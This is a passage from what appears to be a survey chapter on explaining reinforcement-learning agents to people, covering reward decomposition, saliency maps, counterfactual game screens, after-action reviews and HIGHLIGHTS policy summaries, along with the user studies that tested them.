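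The saving grows with the number of reward types. Erwig and colleagues tested an earlier version, without the second part, on a grid where an agent collects fruit and tries to avoid lightning. There were nine reward types, one for each of eight fruits and one for lightning. In one state, three fruits were worth 0.22 more if the agent moved right instead of up, against disadvantages of 0.20. When they compared right with left, a single fruit at 0.14 outweighed disadvantages of about 0.12. One reward type was enough for the great majority of action pairs. But as these narrow margins show, a short explanation can accompany a close decision, so a user who sees only the winning reason might overestimate the agent's certainty.

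### Training the parts together

The parts add up to a meaningful total only if they all predict rewards for the same future behaviour. An earlier training method, hybrid reward architecture (HRA), does not meet this condition. It trains each part by ordinary Q-learning, so each part predicts the reward the agent would get if it went on to maximise that reward type alone. Suppose an agent can next collect either gold worth 10 or treasure worth 15, and taking either ends the game. The gold part predicts 10 and the treasure part predicts 15, so their sum is 25, although the agent can earn at most 15.

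In Cliffworld, a small grid with cliffs, gold, a monster and treasure, Juozapaitis and colleagues saw an HRA agent reach the cell directly below the best treasure and then walk into a wall until the run ended. The reason was visible only in the separate parts of its predicted reward, not in the total. For every action that kept the game going, the agent predicted the full treasure plus some gold it could still fetch, so it rated taking the treasure at once as the worst choice.

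Their remedy first finds the action with the highest total in the next state, and then updates every part as though the agent will take that action:

a⁺ = the action a′ with the largest Σ Q_c(s′, a′)

Q_c(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q_c(s, a) + α [R_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺)]

In the example a⁺ is the treasure, so the gold part now predicts 0 and the total is 15. The researchers proved that, when a table holds the values, this rule converges to the best policy and to the correct value for each reward type, but they give no such proof for neural networks. Another rule, SARSA, uses the action the agent takes next, even if it isn't the best one, and this small difference mattered in the user study.

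The same group also used the bars to examine an agent that landed a simulated spacecraft well. Its designers had added shaping rewards, small bonuses and penalties that guide learning, for things like low speed and closeness to the landing pad. Near the ground, where the risk of a crash ought to count most, the shaping rewards determined nearly all of the agent's choices. The HRA version of the lander predicted large positive values for penalties, which can only take points away. The researchers traced these predictions to the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights. All of these discoveries came from people who had built the agents and knew what the values ought to look like.

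### Choosing the reward types

Before training starts, someone has to choose reward types that are meaningful to the user. An agent trained on a single reward number has no separate values to plot as bars. *Strategy Masking* (2025) used separate rewards for winning, lying and challenging to steer agents in a game of bluff, and found that more detailed decompositions needed larger networks.

Splitting a reward into components can be partly automated. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite the code of an existing reward function so that it returns named components instead of one number. In *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2019) go further and have the agent learn the split itself. They specify only the number of parts and train the network to make the parts favour different actions. In the submarine game Seaquest, one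 part rose when the submarine surfaced with divers and refilled its oxygen, and the other when it shot sharks. The parts had no names, so the researchers inferred what they stood for by watching the game, which reintroduces some of the guesswork of reading a saliency map.

Reward types can't help much when a game has only one reward, such as a win at the end. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, replace them with features that a person names, whether or not they earn points. The network first predicts how much of each feature will accumulate if the agent carries on with its own policy, for example how much damage each type of unit will do to each base. A second, learned function C then combines these predictions into a Q-value:

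Q(s, a) = C(Q_F(s, a))

where Q_F is the list of predictions. The agent has to choose through the named features, so an explanation in terms of them reflects how it really decides. Ordinary reward decomposition is the special case in which the features are the rewards and C adds them up.

When C is not a simple sum, a difference of 10 in one feature may matter more than the same difference in another. Lin, Lam and Fern handle this with integrated gradients. The method moves in small steps from the predictions for the rejected action to those for the chosen one, and assigns each feature its share of the change in Q. The shares add up exactly to the difference between the two Q-values, so the minimal sufficient explanation works as before.

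The researchers tried this in Tug of War, a two-lane game they built in StarCraft II, where each player buys buildings that send out soldiers and tries to destroy an enemy base. An agent with 17 features won nearly every game against the opponent it had trained with. Against a new opponent, it lost a base in the bottom lane because it bought only one building there, even though it had 1,500 minerals to spend. The bars showed that it correctly predicted a larger purchase would save the base, but it gave even more weight to the damage it expected to do later in the top lane. The researchers think this was probably because its training opponent had never beaten it with that kind of attack. They had not yet tested these explanations on users.

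### The 124-person experiment

Anderson and colleagues tested the original reward bars on people with no background in AI and compared them with saliency maps. A longer account published a year later, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), added measures of workload and an analysis of how participants made their predictions.

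The team wrote its own game so that every participant would judge the same decisions, since people who watch a full strategy game tend to notice different events. The agent controls a tank in the middle of four quadrants. At each decision point, it must attack an object in one quadrant. The object may be a fort, a town, a city or another tank, and may belong to a friend or an enemy. The agent earns points for damaging enemies and loses points when friends or the agent itself take damage. After destroying an object, the tank moves to a new map with its remaining health. The run ends when the tank is destroyed. Participants followed 14 decisions across four runs.

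The agent learned from six types of reward: damage to and destruction of enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities. It had a separate network for each type and trained for 30,000 games with SARSA. To make the saliency maps, the researchers changed one property of an object at a time, such as its size, health or side, and measured how much each predicted reward changed. Such a change has a clear meaning in the game, unlike blurring a patch of an Atari screen.

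The participants came from Oregon State University. The researchers excluded computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course, though about half of those who remained studied engineering and 78% had played strategy games for at least ten hours. Each session lasted about two hours and began with a 20-minute tutorial. The researchers assigned sessions at random to one of four conditions:

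- **Control:** the game map, the agent's action and the score
- **Saliency:** the same, with saliency maps for the chosen action
- **Rewards:** the same as the control, with six reward bars for each of the four possible actions
- **Everything:** the reward bars, and saliency maps for every bar

At each decision point, participants saw the map, clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack and wrote down why. They then saw what the agent did, together with any explanation. Because explanations came after the predictions, they could not reveal the agent's choice in advance, but participants had to apply what they had learned on one map to a different one. They had 12 minutes for the first decision and 8 for each of the others.

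### What people wrote about the agent

After the last decision, participants described how the agent worked. Six of the researchers, two of whom had designed the agent, drew up a scheme for scoring these descriptions. They gave 25 points for each of four ideas: the agent acts consistently, tries to maximise its score, attacks enemies and not friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. They added a few points for subtler observations and deducted a few for mistakes.

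The Everything group scored significantly higher than the control group (p = .005). The published analysis implies a gap of about 23 points, compared with a typical spread of about 31 points within each group. Neither kind of explanation alone significantly improved scores over the control.

The researchers pooled the groups to separate the effects of the two kinds of explanation. Participants who had seen reward bars, alone or with saliency maps, scored significantly higher than those who had not (p = .012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = .086). However, both comparisons include the Everything group, who saw both explanations, so they can't isolate the effect of either one.

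The scoring may also have favoured participants who saw the reward bars. A quarter of the marks were for mentioning that the agent maximises its score, and 36 of the 46 people who mentioned this had seen the bars. The bars display predicted points, and the tutorial described them as the AI's prediction of its future score, so a participant could have picked up the idea from the labels without following any of the trade-offs. That participant would still have learned something about the agent, but less than their total score suggests.

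Other differences were smaller. Nine of the 13 people who said the agent looked ahead had seen reward bars. Ten of the 15 who noticed that it behaved differently when it was about to die had seen saliency maps. Half of all participants saw each kind of explanation, so chance alone would give six or seven of the first group and seven or eight of the second.

Participants with more experience of strategy games tended to give better descriptions in the control group (a correlation of 0.44) and the Saliency group (0.31). In the two groups with reward bars, the correlation was close to zero or slightly negative. Perhaps newcomers learned from the bars what experienced players could work out from the map. With about 31 people in each group, these correlations are uncertain.

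### The "paranoia" in the reward bars

Eight participants, all of whom had seen reward bars, spotted a flaw in the agent that the researchers called paranoia. The agent predicted heavy losses from damage to its own side, even for attacks on enemies, although in practice it never seemed to attack a friend unless it had no alternative. If the bars made no difference, the chance that all eight would have seen them is about 1 in 256, but the researchers picked this result out from 18 categories of comment.

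The SARSA rule is what produced these predictions. While an agent trains, it sometimes takes a random action in order to discover what happens. This agent did so 90% of the time at first and 10% by the end. SARSA updates each value with the action the agent really takes next:

Q_c(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q_c(s, a) + α [R_c + γ Q_c(s′, a′)]

where a′ may be one of the random actions. The values therefore describe an agent that will go on making random moves forever. Once training was over, the researchers switched the random moves off, but the values stayed as they were.

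To illustrate how large the effect can be, suppose that two of the four objects on every future map are friends, and that the agent loses 100 points for attacking a friend. An agent that moves at random 10% of the time attacks a friend in 5% of its decisions, so it loses an average of 5 points per decision. With γ at 0.9, as in the experiment, the expected loss over a long future is 5 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 45 points. The bar for damage to friends would show −45, even though an agent that no longer moves at random would lose nothing.

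These imaginary penalties make every action that keeps the tank alive look 45 points worse than it should. An action that gets the tank killed avoids them, because a dead tank makes no more decisions. The highest-scoring description in the study came close to this explanation. Its writer, from the Everything group, said that the agent had come to put a positive value on destroying itself because survival would bring heavy penalties for damage to allies. Some of the agent's caution was justified, since on a map with only friends it would have had to attack one, but it expected such losses too often.

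The bars accurately showed the agent's estimates, but those estimates were wrong about how it would behave. Juozapaitis and colleagues raise this objection to SARSA in their paper on the method. Reducing the random moves doesn't solve the problem, because the agent has to try inferior actions to learn their values, and the bars must show those values for comparison. Their own rule avoids the problem by assuming the best next action. In the experiment, however, the flaw was useful because it let the researchers see who would find a real fault that nobody had planted. More than 50 of the roughly 62 people who saw the bars did not mention it.

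### Fourteen predictions

The predictions gave no such advantage to any condition. Accuracy did not improve over the 14 decisions, although participants saw the right answer after each one. Every condition, including the control, did best at some decision points. The researchers described three patterns:

| Decision points | Result |
|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5, 13 | At least 75% of the control group predicted correctly |
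| 6, 9, 11 | The control group did best and the Everything group worst |
| 4, 7, 10, 12 | No group did better than 25%, the rate for guessing among four quadrants |

The easy decisions needed no explanation. At points 3 and 5, for example, only one enemy was on the map, so an explanation there can't raise scores much and may only distract.

No group did better than guessing at points 10 and 12. At both points, the agent faced several similar enemies and attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest, so no simple rule predicted its choice. Everyone in the Rewards group got point 10 wrong. Anderson and colleagues think these participants needed the saliency maps to see how much the tank's own health mattered. The Everything group, which had those maps, did best at both points.

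At points 4 and 7, an enemy tank threatened a friendly city and the agent attacked something else. Most people expected it to attack the tank, because the tank was weak or the city needed help. The papers report that 77% of answers at point 4 were wrong, but also that only 19 people were right, which would make it 85%. About two-thirds of those 19 had seen reward bars, and the two groups with bars did best at both points. None of the six reward types covered damage to enemy tanks, so a user who studied the bars could learn that the agent earned nothing directly by attacking one. Reward decomposition should convey this kind of fact well, and the bars did seem to help, but too few people used the information to lift either group with bars above chance.

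The researchers attribute the Everything group's poor results at points 6, 9 and 11 to overload. These participants had 24 bars and five saliency maps for each bar. At every decision point, they took longer than the control group's time plus the time that each kind of explanation added on its own. They ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups together. Those timeouts were only about 4% of their decisions, so the time limit can't account for much of the problem.

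Answers to a workload questionnaire also suggested overload. People who saw reward bars reported significantly more mental effort than those who saw only saliency maps (p = .007), and the Everything group felt more time pressure than the separate effects of the two explanations would predict. However, the Everything group had maps for all four actions and the Saliency group for only one, so the study can't show whether the overload came from combining the explanations or from the number of maps.

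Point 6 suggests another reason, which is that knowing more about the agent in general can lead to a wrong prediction in a particular case. The agent attacked the enemy with the least health, and one control participant predicted this because it was the weakest target. A participant in the Everything group chose the wrong quadrant, reasoning that the agent attacks enemies with more health, although that idea earned marks in the written descriptions.

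### Why a better description need not bring a better prediction

Anderson and colleagues looked for an explanation in the reasons people gave for their predictions. The table shows how often the average participant used each kind of reason over the 14 decisions.

| Reason given | Control | Saliency | Rewards | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something on the current map | 11.6 | 11.2 | 9.1 | 10.4 |
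| An earlier action of the agent | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| An earlier explanation | – | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| What the next explanation would look like | – | 1.0 | 3.5 | 3.3 |

People who had seen reward bars often tried to predict the next set of bars. They asked themselves which target would bring the most points for damage and destruction, and chose it. In the Everything group, 91% of these imagined explanations involved only the bars, not the saliency maps. The Rewards group also referred to the current game map significantly less than the other groups. The researchers suspect that the bars, which were in a different part of the screen, drew attention away from the map, but they did not track eye movements.

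Imagining the bars is a sensible strategy, since the agent chooses the action with the highest total. But it requires numbers that a person knows only roughly. In the example of the two forts, the agent prefers the big fort by 15 points. Someone who knows all three reward types and understands the trade-off, but overestimates the extra damage to friends by 20 points, will predict the small fort. The same person could still write an excellent description of the agent, because that requires knowing which considerations count and in which direction, but not how much each one counts on a particular map.

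Researchers also marked the two tests by different standards, comparing participants' descriptions with the ideas the designers wanted the agent to follow and their predictions with what it did. Where the agent departed from its design, a participant who agreed with the designers could still predict its action wrongly. With 14 decisions, a few unusual ones can determine the overall prediction score, and averaging them would have hidden where the bars helped and where they got in the way. The game was also far simpler than StarCraft II, where a player has about 10²⁶ possible actions, too many to show bars for each.

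Anderson and colleagues recommend showing explanations on demand, so that people can ask for help with hard decisions and skip it on easy ones. That would have given the Everything group much less to read. But it relies on users to notice when they need help, and at decision point 4 many of those who were wrong thought they had a good reason for their answer.

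## Finding an agent's faults with altered game screens and structured reviews

Eight people in the 124-person experiment noticed a flaw in the agent that they had not been asked to look for. Other DARPA-funded studies at Oregon State University explicitly asked people to find faults. One group of researchers altered game screens to show when an agent would have acted differently. Another adapted a military debriefing routine to have people examine an agent's decisions in a fixed order. Both groups wanted to help people with no background in AI judge whether an agent was fit to use.

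### The nearest screen with a different action

A counterfactual state is the current game screen changed as little as possible so that the agent would choose a different action. In one example from Space Invaders, the agent moves left and shoots, but it would move right if one alien were gone. A saliency map might mark the same alien, but it would not show what the agent would do without it.

The method first appeared in *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2019). Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, describe it in full and test it on people. They start with a trained agent and leave its weights alone. Most of the agent's network condenses the last four frames into 256 numbers, its internal state, and a final layer turns these into a probability for each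 action. The researchers then train four more networks:

- The encoder condenses the current screen into 16 numbers.
- The discriminator predicts the agent's action probabilities from those 16 numbers.
- The generator redraws the screen from the 16 numbers and the action probabilities.
- The Wasserstein auto-encoder condenses the agent's internal state into 128 numbers and expands it again. It arranges these numbers so that a small step usually leads to another state the agent could plausibly be in.

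Training rewards the encoder when the discriminator fails to predict the agent's action. The 16 numbers therefore tend to hold only information unrelated to the action, such as the background, and the generator has to get the rest from the action probabilities. Without this training against the discriminator, the generator made no use of the probabilities, because the 16 numbers were enough to redraw the whole screen.

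To make a counterfactual state, the method:

1. Takes a screen and an alternative action, a′.
2. Computes the screen's 16 numbers and holds them fixed.
3. Searches near the agent's condensed internal state, z₀, for a state z that makes a′ more probable.
4. Converts z into action probabilities.
5. Passes these probabilities and the original 16 numbers to the generator, which draws the new screen.

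The search in step 3 looks for the z that minimises

‖z − z₀‖² + log(1 − π(a′))

where π(a′) is the probability of the alternative action. The first term grows as z moves away from the original state, and the second falls as a′ becomes more likely. Suppose one candidate has a squared distance of 0.2 and gives a′ a probability of 0.6. Its score is 0.2 + log 0.4 = −0.72. Another gives a′ a probability of 0.65 but has a squared distance of 0.5, so its score is −0.55. The search prefers the closer one. It would be simpler to set the probability of a′ to 1, but the agent rarely produces such a distribution, and the generator could then draw an unrealistic screen.

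"As little as possible" thus refers to the agent's internal state, not to the picture. The pictures can also contain errors. One counterfactual for the game Seaquest showed two submarines, although none of the generator's training images had more than one. Small objects such as bullets sometimes disappeared.

### Spotting the blind Space Invaders agent

Olson and colleagues first checked whether the pictures looked real. Thirty people rated 30 Space Invaders screens from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real frames averaged 4.97, counterfactual states 4.00, and pictures from a stripped-down version of the method 1.93. The difference between real frames and counterfactual states was not statistically significant, but the gap of almost a full point suggests that people could often tell them apart.

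In the main study, 60 people had to identify which of two Space Invaders agents was faulty. The researchers struggled to build an agent with a suitable fault. An agent that could see only half the screen played only in that half, which was obvious to viewers. Hiding the barriers made no difference, because the agent learned where they were. When the researchers hid the bullets, the agent spent most of the game sheltering. Finally, they hid the agent's own ship. After much longer training, this agent scored about as well as the normal one, and people couldn't pick it out by watching it play.

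Participants played the game for five minutes, watched a video of each agent, and said which one was malfunctioning and what it could not see. They then went through 20 explanations, ten for each agent, and noted which objects the agent seemed to pay attention to. Each explanation showed the original screen, the altered screen, and a third picture highlighting the differences. At the end, participants saw a chart of their own notes and answered the first two questions again.

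Half the participants saw counterfactual states, and the other half saw real frames. To choose each real frame, the researchers searched 25 million recorded frames for those in which the agent took a different action, then picked the one with the most similar internal state.

| Explanation | Right agent, before | Right agent, after | Right flaw, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual states | 17 of 30 (57%) | 27 of 30 (90%) | 60% |
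| Nearest recorded frames | 19 of 30 (63%) | 14 of 30 (47%) | 17% |

Nobody in either group had named the right flaw after the videos alone. Both groups had a second chance to answer and saw a chart of their notes, so neither the second chance nor the chart can explain why only one group improved. The recorded frames were real, but even the closest match could contain many extra aliens or come from a new game. One frame showed the blind agent's ship in a different place, which hid the flaw participants were looking for.

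Counterfactual states made the flaw easier to see. The ship's position had no influence on the blind agent's choices, so the generator never moved it. Participants only had to notice that the ship stayed still, much as viewers of the hint-pixel agent only had to notice colour in an odd place. The researchers also chose a setting for the blind agent that made the changes on its screens more visible. Someone testing an unfamiliar agent would have to find a good setting by trial and error.

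### Checking that the agent would act differently

A counterfactual state should make the agent choose the alternative action, but nothing in Olson and colleagues' training procedure directly requires this. They argued against judging quality by the agent's response, since an agent may also choose the intended action when shown a picture that any person would recognise as fake. That is a good reason not to rely on this measure alone, but the explanation is still false if the agent doesn't choose the alternative action.

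In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), including Olson, measured how often the agent responded as intended and proposed a simpler method. They treat the problem as image translation, like turning a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra. They let the agent play and group the screens by the action it chose, such as "left" or "right". A generative adversarial network (GAN) then learns to turn a screen from one group into a screen from another. It consists of a generator G, which draws pictures, and a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real screens.

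Training penalises the generator for three kinds of error. The picture may look unlike a real screen, or the discriminator, which also learns to predict the agent's action, may not match it to the action a′. The third penalty is for changing more than necessary:

‖s − G(G(s, a′), a)‖

Here the generator G turns the original screen s into a screen for action a′, then turns that back into one for action a. Any information lost counts as an error, so the error is usually lower when G leaves irrelevant objects unchanged. The method needs only the agent's choices, not access to its network.

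The table shows how often each method's pictures made the agent take the intended action.

| Agent | Olson's method | GANterfactual-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, rewarded most for eating blue ghosts | 28% | 59% |
| Pac-Man, rewarded only for power pills | 20% | 49% |
| Pac-Man, rewarded for staying alive | 20% | 46% |
| Space Invaders, normal | 18% | 70% |
| Space Invaders, blind to its ship | 17% | 53% |

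The agents had five or six actions, so an agent that picked at random would take the intended action 17% to 20% of the time. Olson's method did little better, even on the two Space Invaders agents from the original study. Its pictures could still reveal the blind agent, because participants only had to notice which object never changed, but the pictures were much less reliable as evidence of what the agent would do.

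GANterfactual-RL also failed about half the time on Pac-Man. This may be partly because its discriminator learns only an approximation of the agent's behaviour. The test was also artificial, because these agents take the last four frames as input and the researchers gave them four copies of the same picture, so nothing appeared to move.

In the user study, participants recruited on Mechanical Turk saw five important moments from each Pac-Man agent's play and chose up to two objects as most important to its strategy. They earned a point if they picked the right object and no wrong ones. A control group saw only the original screens, while two other groups could also move a slider that turned each screen into its counterfactual.

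The GANterfactual-RL group averaged 1.65 out of three points, significantly higher than both the group with Olson's pictures (1.18) and the control group (0.8). However, the researchers had excluded seven of the GANterfactual-RL group's original 30 members and nobody from the control group. Some participants could be excluded for never looking at the counterfactuals, but this rule could not apply to the control group, so part of the advantage may come from having removed careless participants.

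Better knowledge of the agents' strategies did not help people choose between them. When participants chose which of two agents they would want to play for them, either to score more points or to survive longer, the three groups did about equally well. Huber and colleagues suggest that this choice also requires knowledge of the game. In Pac-Man, an aggressive agent can earn more points by eating blue ghosts, but people often assume that an agent that survives longer will score more. The counterfactuals did not make participants more satisfied either. The control group was significantly more satisfied than the group with Olson's pictures, and some participants complained about visual errors in the counterfactuals.

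Saulières found only five methods that explain an agent through counterfactual states, three of them based on GANs.

### What people ask while a game is running

Counterfactual states answer a "why not" question. To find out which questions matter to people who follow a game, Dodge, Penney and colleagues (2017), in *How the Experts Do It*, studied professional StarCraft II commentators. These commentators explain a fast game to an audience that can't ask questions, so they have to guess what viewers want to know. The researchers took one game from each of ten tournament matches, with 16 commentators in all, removed the jokes and sorted the remaining 1,024 explanations by the question each one answered. Penney, Dodge and colleagues (2021), in *The Shoutcasters, the Game Enthusiasts, and the AI*, give these counts:

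| Question | Explanations that answered it |
|---|---|
| What is happening? | 595 |
| What could happen? | 376 |
| How should someone play here? | 233 |
| How good was that move? | 112 |
| Why did the player do that? | 27 |
| Why didn't the player do something else? | 6 |

The counts add up to more than 1,024 because some explanations answered several questions. Fewer than 3% of the explanations gave a reason for a player's action, although earlier research on simpler AI systems had found that users most wanted to know why.

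Penney and colleagues attribute the difference to time pressure. To explain why a player is building air defences, a commentator has to connect an enemy aircraft seen earlier with an attack that may come later, all while the game continues. Commentators often just described what was happening and what might follow, which let knowledgeable viewers work out the reason themselves.

Commentary shows what experts choose to explain and only indirectly what viewers would ask, so the researchers also had ten pairs of StarCraft players study a recorded game. They told the players that one side was an AI, although humans played both sides. The players could pause and rewind, but they too looked for "what" more than "why". There was so much to look at that they spent most of their effort keeping track of events. A tool for finding faults may therefore need to prompt people to ask why, as well as give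 them time to do so.

### A debriefing routine for agents

The US Army developed the after-action review in the mid-1970s to help soldiers learn from training exercises. A leader takes the group through what was supposed to happen, what did happen, why, and what to do differently. Mai, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping It "Organized and Logical"*, turned this into after-action review for AI, or AAR/AI, in which one person assesses an agent with the help of a facilitator:

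1. The facilitator explains the rules of the game and of the review.
2. The facilitator explains the agent's objective.
3. The assessor says what should happen next.
4. The assessor watches the next part of the game and describes what happened.
5. The assessor suggests why it happened and examines the agent's own explanation.
6. The assessor says what the agent should have done differently and whether to trust it with such decisions.
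7. After repeating steps 3 to 6 for other decisions, the assessor draws overall conclusions.

The researchers used Tug of War, the two-lane StarCraft II game from the work on embedded self-predictions. Both players make their purchases in secret each round. Marines beat immortals, immortals beat banelings, and banelings beat marines. If all the bases survive 40 rounds, the player with the weakest base loses.

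The agent in these studies looks two rounds ahead. One neural network picks promising actions for both players, and a second predicts the state each pair of actions would lead to. The first network then estimates the chance of winning from each state predicted after two rounds. The agent chooses the action with the best result, assuming the opponent makes the most damaging reply. The explanation is a diagram of part of this search.

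Here is an invented example, with one round instead of two:

| Agent buys | Chance of winning after reply A | After reply B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marines | 70% | 40% | 40% |
| Banelings | 60% | 55% | 55% |

The agent buys banelings. If the network had wrongly estimated the 40% as 90%, the worst case for marines would be 70%, and the agent would make the wrong purchase. If it had wrongly estimated the 60% as 80%, the worst case for banelings would still be 55%, and the agent would still buy them. The researchers call an error in the agent's reasoning a fault and a visibly bad decision a failure. The second error is a fault that causes no failure, so someone who only watched the game could not find it.

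Mai and colleagues tried the routine on 11 students who thought aloud as they worked. All but one said it helped, mostly because it kept their thinking organised. The researchers coded the students' answers in much the same way as the commentators' explanations. About 14% of the answers (107 of 750) concerned why something had happened, compared with under 3% for the commentators, though the students had been asked "why" directly. Several students also thought the agent had a long-term plan, although it looked only two rounds ahead.

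*After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) added a study that compared the full search diagram with a version that showed only the values of the available actions. With the full diagram, participants could show that some of the agent's predictions were wrong, because these were specific claims about future states. Neither study had a group that worked without the routine. Alan Fern, one of the researchers, says in AIhub's *pulling back the curtain on neural networks* (2022) that success varied widely when people explored the agent freely, which suggested that they needed a structured process.

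### Ten bugs, with and without the routine

*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) tested this in an experiment with 65 people. All had played real-time strategy games for at least ten hours, and none had taken a class in AI. A coin flip determined whether each person worked with the routine (33 people) or without it (32). The sessions were video calls lasting about two hours.

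Participants knew the agent would lose the game, and they looked for problems in its search diagrams at two points in it. The diagrams contained ten bugs. In one, the agent predicted that a base would go from 20 health points to 100, although bases can't recover in this game. In another, its predicted chance of winning fell from over 99% to 0.1% because it bought two marines instead of one. The researchers had found these kinds of errors in the agent's own predictions, but they exaggerated nine of the ten bugs because people in trial runs rarely noticed small errors.

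Both groups saw the same diagrams, predicted the agent's next move and then described what it had done. Only the AAR/AI group had to explain why the agent acted that way and say what they would change. This group also answered similar questions about each problem they found and could label it. They had to finish one row of the diagram before starting another, while the other group could move around freely.

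Each bug was worth two points, one for marking the right place and one for describing the error. The researchers calculated two scores:

recall = points ÷ (2 × number of bugs)

precision = points ÷ (2 × number of problems reported)

Someone who reported 13 problems and earned 5 points would have a recall of 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25 and a precision of 5 ÷ 26 = 0.19. That is close to the average for the AAR/AI group.

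| | With AAR/AI | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall | 0.233 | 0.080 |
| Precision | 0.179 | 0.116 |

The difference in recall was large (p < .0001). The difference in precision was smaller and only just significant (p = .046), but it shows the AAR/AI group did not find more bugs merely by reporting everything. More people in the AAR/AI group found each of the ten bugs, and their average recall was about three times as high. Khanna and colleagues describe them as almost six times as likely to find any given bug, but this is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference in likelihood.

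Even with the routine, people earned less than a quarter of the available points, and most of their reports did not match a known bug. The researchers had deliberately not defined what counted as a problem, telling participants, "If you think it's a problem, it's a problem," so some of the unmatched reports may have been reasonable criticisms of the agent's strategy.

The experiment can't show which part of the routine helped. The AAR/AI group spent significantly more time on both decisions, so some of the gain may come from longer study, although encouraging longer study may be part of how the routine works. Within that group, people whose labels named a concept, such as "bad prediction" or "nexus health", tended to score higher, with correlations of about 0.45 to 0.54. Writing the labels may have helped them see patterns, or people who already understood the diagram may have written better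 labels.

*Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) proposes a related debriefing, the After-Action Explanation, for people who work in a team with an AI agent.

### Finding a fault is not predicting a move

In a fault-finding task, participants judge the agent against a standard, such as the rules of the game, whereas in a prediction task they are assessed on how well they anticipate the agent's actions. A participant who knows the rules can see that a base can't go from 20 health points to 100, even without knowing what the agent will buy.

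None of these experiments scored predictions of the agent's next action. Olson and colleagues chose not to because Anderson and colleagues had found that participants struggled to make such predictions. Huber and colleagues tested whether people could identify an agent's strategy and choose between agents. Khanna and colleagues collected predictions only to get participants thinking about the agent's reasoning. The good results for counterfactual states and AAR/AI therefore do not conflict with the poor prediction scores in the 124-person experiment.

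Fault-finding is closer to the work of DARPA's test pilots, but the participants in both fault-finding experiments knew there was something to find. Olson and colleagues told theirs that one of the two agents had a malfunction, and Khanna and colleagues told theirs that the agent would lose. A test pilot doesn't know in advance whether an agent is faulty, and also has to recognise when it is sound. Neither experiment asked people to judge whether a single agent that might or might not be faulty was fit to use.

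## Policy summaries: choosing which moments of behaviour to show

Participants in the after-action review experiment examined an agent at two points in one game, but to judge whether an agent is fit for use, a person needs to know how it behaves in many situations. Nobody can watch thousands of hours of play, and a few clips picked at random may show very little, because most of those hours would be uneventful, like a self-driving car's time in a traffic jam. A policy summary is a small set of states or short clips chosen to convey how an agent behaves overall. Researchers have chosen these moments mainly by how much is at stake in each, or by how well a viewer could work out the rest of the policy from them.

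### The gap between the best and the worst action

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, score each state by how much the agent's choice matters there, judged by the agent's own Q-values:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

The maximum and minimum cover all the actions available to the agent. If every action leads to about the same future reward, the score is close to zero.

While the agent plays, the HIGHLIGHTS algorithm keeps a list of the highest-scoring states, up to a fixed number. Once the list is full, a new state replaces the lowest-scoring one only if it scores higher. The algorithm also saves the frames before and after each state, because a single picture of Pac-Man next to a ghost doesn't show whether he escaped. After adding a state, it waits before considering another so that clips don't overlap.

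The most important states in a game often look alike, so a summary can show the same scene several times. A second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state with the most similar state already on the list. The new state can replace only that state, and must score higher to do so.

Suppose a Pac-Man agent meets these five (invented) states, well apart from one another, and the summary has room for two clips:

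| Order | State | Best Q-value | Worst Q-value | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An empty corridor lined with pellets | 41 | 38 | 3 |
| 2 | A power pill within reach, ghosts nearby | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | The first corridor again, with a ghost closing in | 50 | 8 | 42 |
| 4 | A junction far from any ghost | 44 | 37 | 7 |
| 5 | The same chase in a later game, the ghost one step closer | 51 | 6 | 45 |

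- **HIGHLIGHTS:** States 1 and 2 fill the list. State 3 replaces state 1, state 4 scores too low, and state 5 replaces state 2. The summary shows two nearly identical chases.
- **HIGHLIGHTS-DIV:** State 3 most resembles state 1 and replaces it. State 4 scores lower than both states on the list. State 5 most resembles state 3 and replaces it. The summary shows one chase and the power pill.

### Choosing the better Pac-Man player

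Amir and Amir tested the summaries by asking people to choose between agents. They trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, after which the agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Each summary had five clips of 40 states, with the score hidden. Participants watched summaries of two agents and chose the one they would want to play on their behalf. They earned a bonus if they picked the stronger agent.

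In the first experiment, 40 people saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries, randomly chosen clips, and clips from the start of play. They chose the better agent more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with either alternative. The advantage over the opening clips was large and held for every pair of agents. The advantage over random clips was smaller, and among individual pairs it was significant only for the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games. The opening clips were especially misleading when people compared the weakest agent with the strongest, apparently because the strongest took more risks early and viewers expected it to get caught.

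A second experiment, with 48 new participants, added HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. This time HIGHLIGHTS beat random clips for all three pairs of agents. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV improved on HIGHLIGHTS only for the two weakest agents, which were the hardest to tell apart. Participants often explained their choice between these two by saying that a ghost had caught one of them in its summary. They were right about which agent was weaker, but a strong agent also gets caught sometimes, and five clips can't show how often. Amir and Amir therefore recommend that summaries tell viewers how likely each situation is.

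People's confidence did not reliably reflect their accuracy. In the second experiment, they were right more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but no more confident. The researchers suspect that viewers think a short summary is enough because they don't know what it leaves out.

### Critical states and when to take control

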